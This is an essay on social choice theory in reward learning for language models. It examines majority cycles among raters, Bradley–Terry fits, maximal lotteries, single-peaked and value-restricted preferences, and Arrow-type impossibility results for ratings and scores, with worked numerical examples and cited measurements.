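The Luce model is a poor basis for an argument against rewards, because it implies that a reward exists. If a and b have weights λ(a) and λ(b), a rater prefers a to b with odds of λ(a) to λ(b). This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of ln λ. Majorities in the population the raters come from therefore never form a cycle, and one reward matches all of them. The cycles appear because m raters are a small sample of that population.

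Suppose three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, so the population prefers the first to the second by two to one, the second to the third by two to one, and the first to the third by four to one. These preferences contain no cycle, but a panel of three raters produces one about 2.5% of the time, and a developer who matched every majority on that panel would be fitting noise. With 101 raters, the chance of a cycle is below one in a thousand.

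For cycles to become certain, the number of responses has to grow. Dong and colleagues instead describe the theorem as showing that cycles become certain as the pool of raters grows. If the weights differ and the number of responses stays the same, adding raters eventually makes cycles rare.

The limit on the weights also matters, because it gives every new response a fixed minimum chance of appealing to a rater more than the best one does. Suppose one response has 20 times the weight of each of 1,000 rivals, so about 95% of the population prefers it to any one of them. In a panel of three raters, a majority would prefer a given rival 0.66% of the time, so the favorite would lose to six or seven rivals on average. With 39 raters, the chance of losing to a given rival is about 1 in 10¹⁶. The theorem still implies that the favorite will eventually lose to some response, but only after the model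 has written an impractically large number of them.

Real populations may not follow a Luce model. If people fall into groups with different tastes, cycles can persist however many raters the developer hires, as they would in a population split equally among the three necklace rankings. Liu and colleagues simulated populations with random mixes of the six possible rankings of three responses, with all mixes equally likely, and about 6% had a cycle. This figure is more relevant to reward learning than the limit theorem, although real populations aren't random mixes either.

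### What a cycle costs

Even a genuine cycle may not affect the answer users get. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of raters. The fourth also has the highest Borda score, so the Bradley–Terry fit puts it first. The fit reverses two of the three majorities in the cycle, although reversing one would have been enough to break it. However, both reversed majorities were only 51%.

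A developer can also choose which majority preferences to ignore. Nasipuri and colleagues remove enough majority preferences to break every cycle, never removing a unanimous one, and require the reward to respect the rest. Because nothing beats a Condorcet winner, it can't be part of a cycle, so it always keeps first place. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), which describes a public dataset of chatbot conversations, merges raters' rankings using ranked pairs, a voting method that also breaks cycles.

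The size of the majorities also matters. Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the extra prediction error that cycles cause in a reward model, and cycles with narrow majorities add little to this bound. In a cycle of three equal majorities, the extra loss per comparison is about 0.057 if the majorities are two to one, but only 0.0002 if they are 51 to 49.

None of this helps if there is no Condorcet winner and the best responses form a cycle with large majorities. Whichever response the model gives, most raters would then prefer a particular alternative. But matching majority preferences is only one aim, and raters may be content with several responses. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) examined 107 prompts with three annotators each and found that for 79.4% of the prompts, at least two thirds of the annotators considered more than one response acceptable. On such prompts, a model could misrank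 the acceptable responses and still give an answer that most people accept.

Developers also usually ask raters to rank only a few responses at a time. InstructGPT's raters ranked at most nine. Even if three raters ranked nine responses completely at random, one response would be a Condorcet winner about 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that raters usually see only a few responses and that developers stop training before the model settles on a single answer. Reinforcement learning does choose among far more responses than anyone ranks, but nobody observes which responses a majority prefers among most of them.

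### Measured rates in elections

Elections provide the largest samples of real rankings. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, checked four collections for Condorcet winners.

| Collection | Elections | Average options | Average voters | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 538 | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% |
| Scottish councils | 1,070 | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% |
| Australia | 328 | 6 | 48,475 | 100% |
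| Online polls | 22,309 | 9* | 33* | 73.6% |

*These averages cover only the polls that had a winner.

The online polls are the closest to reward learning, because they have many options and few voters. But a missing winner doesn't always mean a cycle, since small groups often tie. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) partly separates the two cases. In its collection, which includes sports results and rankings of cities, 86% of elections had a Condorcet winner and another 8% had an option that tied with at least one rival and lost to none. For the city rankings, the figures were only 37% and 28%. Counting winners can also miss cycles, because the options that lose to the winner may form a cycle among themselves.

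The two American exceptions were real cycles, but some of the margins were tiny. In a 2021 Minneapolis council election with roughly 10,000 voters, Yusra Arab beat Cam Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Robin Wonsley Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 15.

### Measured rates in preference datasets

The measurement closest to reward learning is for images. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) used nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony. For each criterion, five professional designers ranked four graphic designs, made by four AI models, for each of 80 prompts. The majorities formed a cycle for between 6.2% and 15.0% of prompts, depending on the criterion, and in 84 of the 720 sets of rankings overall (11.7%). Five people ranking four designs at random would produce a cycle 21.1% of the time.

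For comparison, the researchers repeatedly drew five people and four items from three older datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Draws | Draws with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | AI-generated images | 20,000 | 6.0% |
| Sushi | kinds of sushi | 20,000 | 10.7% |
| MovieLens | films | 24,000 | 14.6% |

These draws overlap heavily, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent panels. The HPSv2 draws, for example, all come from 400 prompts with ten raters each. MovieLens users rated films from 1 to 5 instead of ranking them, so many of the rankings derived from their ratings must depend on how the researchers broke ties.

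Even if these rates are accurate, they describe panels of five. Some of the cycles would probably disappear in a larger panel, as they do in the Luce model. The cycle rates also don't support Zhu and colleagues' further claim that rates below chance, together with the level of agreement, rule out factions with different tastes. If designers belonged to two factions with exactly opposite rankings, one faction would always have at least three of the five votes, so the majorities would never form a cycle.

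There seems to be no good published figure for how often human raters' majority preferences over a language model's text responses form cycles, but suitable data may already exist. Researchers could count the cycles directly in the Habermas Machine data that Nasipuri and colleagues used. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset of 2,582 prompts, each annotated by at least ten people, which could also help if the annotations cover every pair of responses.

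Several papers about language models report cycles other than majority cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often an AI judge contradicted itself when comparing long answers to a question, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Each rate measures one judge's inconsistency rather than disagreement among raters. Zhu and colleagues found no such contradictions in their designers' choices, but the designers kept choosing until their rankings settled, which may have removed some.

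*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024) found that removing cycles from preference data improved results on several tasks, and suggested that most of the cycles were noise. The improvement is consistent with this but doesn't rule out real disagreement among the raters.

Other researchers build cycles deliberately. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) takes responses with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changes which quality it compares from one pair to the next so that the preferences form a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses a similar method. These datasets can be used to test whether a model can learn cyclic preferences, but they provide no evidence of how often raters have them.

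### Randomising over a cycle

A developer who faces a cycle can avoid choosing a single winner by using a maximal lottery, which gives each response a probability. If we draw one response from the maximal lottery and another from any other lottery, on average at least as many raters prefer the first response as prefer the second. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that Nash learning from human feedback approximates this rule. They also cite a 2020 result by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule of this kind that satisfies probabilistic versions of Arrow's main conditions.

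In a cycle of three, a maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. This can produce odd results, as in the second American exception, a 2022 school board election in Oakland. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. The lottery would choose Hutchinson 62% of the time, Manigo 33% and Resnick 5%, even though Resnick had the most first-choice votes and Manigo the fewest. Manigo does well because only Manigo beats Hutchinson, the most likely choice.

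Randomising doesn't remove the majority's objection to whichever response comes up. If the three necklace rankings are equally common, two thirds of raters would prefer one particular alternative to the response the user gets. Two users who ask the same question may also get different answers by chance, which is harmless for a necklace but harder to defend for medical advice.

Liu and colleagues argue that this randomness preserves minority preferences, but it does so only when there is no Condorcet winner. If 51% of raters prefer one response to every other, the lottery always picks that response, whatever the other 49% prefer. The lottery can also leave out a response that belongs to a cycle. In another of their examples, majorities link four responses in a single cycle, but the lottery gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth a probability of zero.

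Their argument also depends on the Luce model, in which all raters draw their rankings from the same distribution, so there is no minority with distinct tastes to protect. When three raters produce a cycle among the responses with weights 4, 2 and 1, the lottery gives each response a probability of one third, although the population prefers the first to the second by two to one and to the third by four to one. The extra variety comes from sampling error, and hiring more raters would remove most of it.

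## Raters who differ along one line: do restricted domains escape

Real elections and preference datasets contain fewer cycles than random rankings would, possibly because people often disagree in an orderly way. Suppose raters compare answers of 50, 150 and 400 words to the same question and disagree only about the ideal length. A rater who wants 50 words will rank the 400-word answer last, one who wants 400 will rank the 50-word answer last, and nobody will rank the 150-word answer last.

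Social choice theorists call such preferences single-peaked. The responses lie on one line, and on each side of a rater's favorite, the rater likes responses less the further they are from it. Raters can rank responses on opposite sides of their favorite in any order, so a rater whose favorite is 150 words may put either of the other answers second.

Four of the six strict rankings of three responses are single-peaked on a given line, but only 256 of the 362,880 strict rankings of nine responses are. Nine is the most that InstructGPT's raters ranked at a time. The rankings in the necklace cycle can't all be single-peaked on the same line, because a response in the middle can't be any rater's last choice, and in the cycle every response is some rater's last choice.

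### Black's theorem and the median favorite

In 1948, the economist Duncan Black proved that if an odd number of raters have single-peaked preferences, the majority preferences form a ranking. To see why, suppose that majorities preferred a to b, b to c, and c to a. Any two majorities share at least one rater, so some rater prefers a to b and b to c, and ranks the three a, b, c. Likewise, some rater ranks them b, c, a, and another ranks them c, a, b. Each response is then last for one of these raters, but nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks last the response that lies between the other two on the line. So there are no cycles of three, and without ties any longer cycle would contain a cycle of three.

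If the raters are ordered along the line by their favorite responses, the median rater's favorite wins. The median rater and everyone whose favorite is further left prefer it to any response on its right, and together they are a majority. By the same argument, a majority prefers it to any response on its left.

The number of raters has to be odd because ties can break transitivity. Say one rater ranks answers of 50, 150 and 400 words in that order, and another ranks them 150, 400, 50. The 50-word answer ties with both of the others, although both raters prefer 150 words to 400. With an odd number of raters, majority voting on each pair meets all of Arrow's conditions except universal domain.

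Choosing the median favorite is also strategyproof. A rater whose favorite is left of the median can change the result only by reporting a favorite to the right of it, which can only move the result further from what they want. Averaging is not strategyproof. If three raters want answers of 50, 150 and 400 words, the average is 200, but the third can raise it to 400 by asking for 1,000. The median is 150 either way. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, credit the strategyproofness result to Hervé Moulin. Moulin also showed that a developer can add fixed ballots without giving anyone a reason to lie. Suppose the line runs from bold to cautious answers. With three raters and two extra ballots at the cautious end, the median is the favorite of the most cautious rater.

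### Reward models don't use the line

A Bradley–Terry fit can contradict the majority and violate Arrow's independence condition even when every rater's preferences are single-peaked. Suppose 55 raters rank answers of three lengths in the order 50, 150, 400 words, and 45 rank them 150, 400, 50. This is profile 1 of the front-door example with lengths instead of colors, so the fit puts the 150-word answer first, although a majority prefers the 50-word answer. If the 45 raters then move the 400-word answer to last place, all the rankings are still single-peaked on the same line. The Borda scores become 0.775 for the 50-word answer and 0.725 for the 150-word answer, so the fit now puts the 50-word answer first, although no rater has changed how they rank these two answers against each other.

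Nash learning from human feedback does better, because its ideal model always writes a response that beats every other by a majority. But raters who compare responses can report rankings that don't fit the line. Suppose three raters rank answers by word count, from best to worst: 50, 150, 400; 150, 400, 50; and 400, 150, 50. If they are honest, the model writes 150 words. If the third rater claims to prefer 50 words to 150, the reports form a cycle, and the model writes each length a third of the time. The third rater gains from this false report if the 150-word answer is worth less than half as much to them as their favorite, counting their last choice as zero. A developer can prevent this by asking each rater for a preferred length, but only if length is what the raters disagree about.

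### Value restriction and imperfect lines

In 1966, Amartya Sen found a broader condition that prevents cycles, called value restriction. For every three responses, there must be one that no rater ranks best of the three, or one that no rater ranks worst, or one that no rater ranks in the middle. The proof above covers this condition, because a cycle needs raters with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, and among those three raters each response is ranked best once, middle once and worst once.

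Single-peaked preferences satisfy the condition because nobody ranks the middle response worst. A polarising response, such as an answer that takes one side in a political dispute, can also satisfy it. If every rater puts that response either first or last of the three, the three can't form a cycle. Each set of three can meet the condition through a different response and a different place that response never takes, so raters don't need to agree on how the responses are arranged along one line.

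Real raters will rarely all fit one line, but a few exceptions have a limited effect. Suppose a share ε of raters don't fit, and three responses form a cycle. Let B be the response that lies between the other two on the line. One of the others, A, beats B, and the third, C, beats A. Raters who agree with both majorities rank B last, which raters who fit the line never do, so at most a share ε agree with both. The two majorities therefore add up to at most 1 + ε, and the smaller is at most (1 + ε)/2. If 2% of raters don't fit, a cycle is still possible, but at least one of its majorities is no larger than 51%.

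### Two features are enough for a cycle

People often disagree about more than one quality of a response. For example, suppose three responses each have two features, which are their coordinates on a unit circle at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Three raters have linear rewards, with weight vectors of length one pointing to 20, 140 and 260 degrees. A rater's reward for a response is then the cosine of the angle between the rater's weight vector and the response's feature vector.

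| | Response at 0° | Response at 120° | Response at 240° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater at 20° | 0.94 | −0.17 | −0.77 |
| Rater at 140° | −0.77 | 0.94 | −0.17 |
| Rater at 260° | −0.17 | −0.77 | 0.94 |

Two of the three raters prefer the first response to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first. The exact angles don't matter much, since a rater at any angle between 0 and 60 degrees has the same ranking as the one at 20.

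Linear rewards restrict the domain severely. With nine responses and two features, they allow at most 72 strict rankings, far fewer than the 256 that a single line allows. But raters whose rankings come from those 72 can still produce a majority cycle, which is impossible with the 256, so the number of rankings a domain excludes doesn't show whether it prevents cycles. Adding features loosens the restriction, and with 15 features, raters can rank 16 suitably placed responses in any order.

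With two features, majority preferences can't form a cycle if all raters agree about one of the features. Suppose everyone likes accuracy, and they differ only in how much they like or dislike length relative to it. If we order the raters by that relative weight, then for any two responses, everyone who prefers the first is on one side of some cut-off. The median rater is always on the majority's side, so the majority preferences match that rater's ranking, which has no cycles. With a third feature, cycles are possible again, because raters who all value accuracy can still have the circle's preferences among three equally accurate responses.

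### Restricted domains that still force dictatorship

Arrow's proof uses only three responses at a time. In 1979, Ehud Kalai, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite used this fact to show that his theorem still holds on some restricted domains. Three responses form a free triple if raters can rank them in any of the six possible orders. Within a free triple, the first step of Arrow's proof still works, so a group that can decide one pair can decide the other two. Overlapping free triples extend this power to other pairs. If they connect all the pairs that raters can disagree about, and there are at least two such pairs, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions on the domain is a dictatorship.

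Linear rewards with two features form such a domain whenever no three responses lie on a straight line. Rotating a rater's weight vector through a full circle produces all six rankings of any three responses, so every triple is free. Single-peaked preferences on a line have no free triples, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a similar 2002 result on strategyproofness by Bhaskar Dutta and colleagues. It covers a version of single-peaked preferences for spaces with several dimensions, in which each rater has an ideal point. Among rules that may use chance and must choose any ideal point that all the raters share, the only strategyproof ones pick a rater at random and choose that rater's ideal point. The median rule therefore has no equally good counterpart in two dimensions, at least when raters can have any preference of this kind.

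### Voting issue by issue

A developer could instead treat a response as several yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to include a warning, a worked example or a list of sources, and take a majority vote on each. Stanford's textbook chapter explains that this is strategyproof if preferences are separable, meaning whether a rater wants an item doesn't depend on what else the response contains. The chapter warns that goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness may not be separable, since a very helpful answer may necessarily involve some risk. The median-of-rewards method needed its box assumption for a similar reason.

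Even with separable preferences, voting on each item can produce a bundle that everyone likes less than some other bundle. Suppose there are three items a response could include, and each of three raters wants a different one. Each rater gains 3 from their own item and loses 1 from each of the others. Every item loses by two votes to one, so the response contains none of them and everyone gets 0. Including all three would have given everyone 1.

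Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid the need for separable items by treating each pair of options that a deployed model may face as an issue. Raters have linear rewards, and each pair has its own voting rule, which sets the probability of choosing each option. More votes for an option must never make it less likely to be chosen. A rater's total expected reward is then a sum over pairs, and on each pair the rater does best by voting for the option they prefer, so the rule is strategyproof. The rule also meets their definition of unanimity, which is weaker than unanimity on every pair of responses because it requires the best outcome only when all raters have identical preferences.

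They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled judgments approaches a rule of this kind under three conditions:

- raters' rewards are linear in the features that the model uses;
- each pair is as common in deployment as in training;
- raters answer without noise, always choosing the option they prefer.

The deployed model must also keep the fitted probabilities, as in the earlier comparison with drawing a rater at random, so reinforcement learning must not sharpen them as it usually does. But raters no longer have to supply the same share of the judgments on every pair. If only one rater judged a pair, that rater alone decides the result, which gives them no reason to lie but may be unfair to everyone else.

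The result fails when answers are noisy, because raters can then express how strongly they feel. Suppose a rater's reward for option a is 1 higher than for option b. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an honest rater chooses a about 73% of the time. A rater who answers as if the difference were 3 chooses a about 95% of the time, which moves the fitted model toward a. A bigger exaggeration always helps a little more, so the rater has no best report.

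I think this failure matters little, though, because the exaggeration may just be careful answering, and the possible gain is small. A rater who always chooses the preferred option instead of answering with noise gains x/(1 + eˣ) times their share of the judgments, where x is the reward difference between the options. Since x/(1 + eˣ) is never more than 0.28, nobody can gain more than about 0.007 per choice when 40 raters have equal shares.

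The restriction to pairs is a bigger limitation. If a model is shown the three responses on the circle two at a time, it can follow the majority on each pair, and the cycle causes no trouble because the model never has to choose among all three. But a chatbot has to choose among all the answers it could write, not just two.

### Deliberation and single-peakedness

List and colleagues tested whether discussion brings preferences closer to single-peaked. They used nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of people spend a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and questioning experts. Across the polls, participants ranked the options on 13 issues before and after the discussions. For each issue, the researchers found the line that fitted the most people and recorded the share it fitted.

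| Issue | Options | Lowest possible share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing tax revenue, New Haven | 4 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Electricity policy, Texas (one of six polls) | 4 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Future of the British monarchy | 3 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Australian head of state | 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

The British figure can fall slightly below its minimum because the lowest possible shares assume no ties. The share rose by 0.10 on average and by 0.13 on the ten less prominent issues, but it didn't rise on the three most prominent (the monarchy, the Australian referendum and New Haven's airport). People who had already heard a lot about an issue may have had less to gain from the weekend. Participants who did well on factual questions afterwards moved further toward a shared line than those who did badly (0.15 against 0.05).

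List and colleagues suggest that the increase arises because discussion can lead people to agree on what they disagree about. In their example, people come to see energy policy as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, place coal, gas and wind in that order, and then rank them by distance from their own favorite. The increase doesn't come from people agreeing about what to do, since first choices became more concentrated on only four of the 13 issues.

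This is good evidence that discussion can help, but preferences remained far from single-peaked on most issues. Even at 0.80, the best result among the four-option issues, there could still be a cycle whose narrowest majority was as large as 60%. Contractors who judge responses usually work alone, and no developer could hold a weekend discussion for every prompt. Developers might be able to hold one for a few contested policies, such as how a model should discuss elections.

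### How many dimensions does real disagreement have?

Some work on reward models assumes that raters differ in only a few ways. *LoRe* (2025) represents each rater's reward as a weighted average of a few basis rewards learned from everybody's data, and *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* relies on *LoRe* for its claim that a low-dimensional space can capture the diversity of raters' preferences. If two basis rewards were enough, there would be no majority cycles, because every rater would lie between the same two extremes and the median rater's ranking would again match every majority. Cycles are possible with three basis rewards.

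The best recent test found no such structure. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) split each person's reward into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation. They fitted this model to PRISM, which has participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, which has participants from five. Both datasets record who made each judgment. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted about 67% of held-out choices, and adding the personal part changed that by less than 0.1 percentage points. It didn't improve predictions for people with more than 200 comparisons each, either. The researchers also report that a bug in *LoRe*'s released preprocessing code affected its published accuracies.

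The method can find personal preferences when they are strong. In artificial data with planted differences, a person's own fitted reward predicted their choices 40 percentage points better than another person's did. Adding an artificial preference to PRISM's data raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones the features don't represent well.

These results don't mean that raters agree. The shared reward fails to predict about a third of choices, possibly because of noise, missing features, or tastes that change from prompt to prompt. Noise is surely part of the cause, since *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that the preferences behind raters' answers are more stable for some tasks and people than for others.

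Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate linear reward with 15 features to each of 2,387 people in Community Alignment and predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. They don't report how well one shared reward would do on the same test, so we can't tell from the 74.5% how much people differ. Under the fitted rewards, the majority on each pair averaged about 80%. As with InstructGPT's raters, a cycle would therefore have to involve pairs that divide people more evenly than usual.

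Other evidence suggests that raters weigh several qualities differently. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that people comparing models' writing agreed barely more often than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). It attributes this mainly to raters weighing aspects of depth differently. That would put them closer to the circle than to a line, though careless answers would also produce agreement this low. Length also played a part in only a minority of the divided MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined.

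A reward model with coarse features can also hide cycles, making disagreement look simpler than it is. In synthetic data from Dong and colleagues, the region containing cycles grew as the number of dimensions increased from one to three. A developer who fits a one-dimensional model and finds no cycles has learned little about the raters.

### Separate lines and selected raters

Raters may differ along a different line on each prompt. They might divide over length on a question about necklaces, over caution on a medical question, and over political slant on a question about party X. If preferences are single-peaked within every prompt, Black's theorem applies to each prompt separately. But the developer has to know the line for each prompt, and a rater's position on one line may reveal little about their position on another. Tastes that vary this way could explain why Eldagla and colleagues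 found no benefit from fitting a personal reward across prompts.

If we choose a line for each prompt after seeing the rankings, we will often find one that fits by chance. When three raters rank three responses at random, some line fits all three rankings 78% of the time. It would be fairer to choose the line using half of a large group of raters, then count how many of the other half fit it. With three responses, random rankings would fit two thirds of the time, so only a higher share would be evidence of a real line.

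Selection can also create a restricted domain. Suppose a developer's researchers have weights pointing to 20 degrees on the circle, and the developer keeps only raters whose weights are within 90 degrees of that. The remaining raters all like movement in the researchers' direction, so the argument about accuracy and length applies, and majority cycles disappear. Screening raters for agreement with researchers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, could have this effect. The dataset would then leave out users whose preferences would have completed the cycle.

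Dropping prompts that divide raters has the same effect, and so does showing raters too narrow a range of responses. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions. If the candidate answers to a prompt all differ mainly in length, raters can only reveal their preferences about length. Those preferences may look single-peaked until a later model gives an answer that differs in another way.

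## Raters who give scores: does cardinal information escape

Besides restricting how raters may disagree, a developer can get around Arrow's theorem by asking raters for more than a ranking. A ranking shows that a rater prefers one response to another, but not by how much. If raters score every response instead, the developer can add up the scores and rank the responses by their totals. That ranking is always transitive and respects unanimity, no rater is a dictator, and the order of two responses doesn't depend on anyone's score for a third. Adding scores avoids Arrow's theorem, but only if it makes sense to compare one rater's scores with another's.

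### Separate scales for separate raters

Suppose two raters score responses a and b.

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 14 | 6 |
| Total after multiplying rater 2's scores by ten | 50 | 60 |

Response a has the higher total at first, but b does after the multiplication. Rater 2's preferences and their relative strengths are the same in both cases, because the multiplication only changes the unit of measurement, like converting meters to feet.

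Unless there is a reason to compare one rater's scale with another's, a rule should give the same ranking when we multiply each rater's scores by a positive number and add a constant, choosing both separately for each rater. In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen proved that this requirement brings back Arrow's conclusion. If there are at least three responses and a finite number of raters, who may give any scores, then a rule that meets the requirement is a dictatorship if it also produces a collective ranking, respects unanimity, and orders any two responses using only the raters' scores for those two.

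The key step is that rescaling can turn a rater's scores for two responses into any other two scores in the same order. If a rater gives a and b the scores u(a) and u(b), with u(a) higher, and we want the scores s and t instead, with s higher, we use

multiplier = (s − t) / (u(a) − u(b))

constant = s − multiplier × u(a)

To turn 10 and 0 into 6 and 5, for example, we multiply by 0.1 and add 5.

If each rater orders a and b the same way in two sets of scores, we can rescale each rater's scores in the first set so that a and b have the same scores as in the second. (If a rater scores them equally, adding a constant is enough.) The rescaling doesn't change the collective ranking, and the scores for a and b now match, so the rule must order a and b the same way in both sets. The collective order of two responses therefore depends only on how each rater orders them. This is Arrow's independence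 condition, so Arrow's theorem applies.

A developer could try to avoid this by setting each rater's best response to 1 and worst to 0. Rescaling a rater's original scores then doesn't change the totals, and no rater is a dictator, so the method must violate one of the other conditions, in this case independence. Suppose rater 1 scores a, b and c at 10, 0 and −10, and rater 2 scores them at 4, 6 and 5. On the new scale, a totals 1 and b totals 1.5. If rater 2 lowers c from 5 to 0, a's total rises to 1.67 and a overtakes b, although neither rater has changed their original score for a or b.

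### What a rule needs to compare

Different rules require different comparisons between raters. Adding up scores requires comparable differences, so that a one-point gain matters equally whichever rater gets it. Putting the worst-off rater first requires comparable levels, so that we can tell which of two raters is worse off.

| What we can compare between raters | Changes that mustn't affect the result | A rule this permits |
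|---|---|---|
| nothing | a separate multiplier and constant for each rater | dictatorship |
| differences | one multiplier for everyone, separate constants | highest total |
| levels | any change that keeps everyone's scores in the same overall order | highest score for the worst-off rater |
| both | one multiplier and one constant for everyone | either of the last two |

Adding 10 to both of rater 1's original scores gives response a scores of 20 and 4, and b scores of 10 and 6. Response a's total is still 8 points higher. But b's lowest score rises from 0 to 6 while a's stays at 4, so the worst-off rule switches to b. Reducing that 20 to 11 leaves the four scores in the same order, and the worst-off rule still picks b. But now b also has the higher total, 16 to 15.

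Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers proved in 1977 that if only differences between scores are comparable across raters, adding up the scores is the only rule that meets Arrow's other conditions, treats raters alike, and favors any response that is better for someone and worse for nobody. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites this 1977 work as the way out of Arrow's theorem, and adds that comparing people requires a measure of how strong their preferences are. Such a measure is necessary for adding up scores but, by Sen's theorem, not sufficient. Rater 2 could report the strength of every preference perfectly and still use a different unit from rater 1.

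Pairwise comparisons can't show how different people's reward levels compare, because choices in the Bradley–Terry model depend only on differences in reward between the options. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide people into types with different rewards. They show that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of these rewards give the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the data. This excludes MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group, and Nash welfare, which multiplies people's rewards together. A developer can still use these methods, but the result may depend on the zero point chosen for each group's reward scale.

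They consider the plain average the natural choice because other weights would count people unequally. But the average counts them equally only if the same formula connects rewards to choices for everybody. Otherwise a rater who answers carefully counts for more than a distracted one who cares just as much.

### Ratings and strength labels

Asking raters for numbers doesn't give them a common scale. One rater's 8 out of 10 may express the same satisfaction as another's 6, and some people avoid the ends of any scale.

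Labels for the strength of a preference have the same problem. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes an earlier project, HelpSteer2-Preference, that studied two ways of using them. One gives stronger preferences more weight in the Bradley–Terry loss, and the other shifts the target reward difference. Suppose 60 raters find a slightly better than b, 40 find b much better than a, and the developer gives these labels weights of 1 and 3. An unweighted fit favors a by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, but a weighted fit favors b by ln(120/60), or about 0.69. The weighted result depends on treating one person's "much better" as equal to three other people's "slightly better".

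Developers can also try to infer the scale during training. But according to the same paper, differences in response length can affect a fitted scale even when preference strength and the length-adjusted reward difference stay the same. A scale that improves training may therefore measure something other than how much raters care.

### How pooled comparisons lose intensity

If all raters share one reward, their inconsistency reveals how strong a preference is. When raters differ, this no longer works.

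Suppose a third of raters favor response y over its rival by 3 units, and the other two thirds favor the rival by 0.976. Members of the first group choose y about 95.3% of the time, and members of the second about 27.4% of the time. Overall y wins

(0.953 + 2 × 0.274) / 3 = 0.50

of its comparisons, so the best fit gives the two responses the same reward. Yet y's average advantage is (3 − 2 × 0.976) / 3, or about 0.35. If nobody had cared which response they got, the pooled data would have looked the same.

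Stronger feelings barely change y's share of wins, because people who already choose y 95% of the time can't choose it much more often. If the first group's preference rose from 3 units to 10, y's average advantage would grow from 0.35 to about 2.7, but its share of wins would rise only from 50% to 51.6%. Halpern and colleagues note that the same share can occur with different averages whenever the formula for choices isn't linear.

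An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how this can favor mediocre responses. Three equally common types of reader value summaries as follows.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins about 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so a Bradley–Terry fit puts it first. Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car as their next vehicle. The Borda score ranked the third of the four answers first, but the average reward ranked the last answer, "not at all likely", first. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the survey didn't measure how strongly people felt, and the researchers instead used a Luce-type formula to infer each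 political group's rewards from how often its members gave each answer.

Relying only on comparisons can lose a large share of the achievable reward. Suppose everyone's rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each rater would choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 99.3% of the time. Under a bound by Gölz and colleagues, quoted by Echenique and colleagues, no method that relies on anonymous comparisons can guarantee more than about 40% of the best average reward, even with unlimited data. Halpern and colleagues report that when raters are very consistent, Nash learning from human feedback comes close to the best possible guarantee. The worst case for a Bradley–Terry fit is at least about twice as bad. These worst-case results don't show how much reward a typical model loses.

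Forced choices also hide indifference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish lasting disagreement from cases where raters had no strict preference but had to pick one. A better estimator can't fix this, because the same data fit both explanations. Letting raters abstain would at least record when they have no preference they want to report.

### Two comparisons from the same rater

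Suppose half the raters in one population always prefer longer answers and half always prefer shorter ones, while everyone in a second population picks at random. With one comparison per rater, both populations split evenly on every pair. Two comparisons per rater clearly distinguish them, because raters in the second population often pick the longer answer once and the shorter answer once, which raters in the first never do.

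*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) proves a much more general result for raters whose rewards are weighted sums of known features. One comparison per rater is enough to find the average of everyone's weights, and therefore the response with the highest average reward, but not how widely the weights are spread. Two comparisons per rater reveal the entire distribution of weights, given enough raters. A developer could then look for responses that do well on average without being terrible for some people.

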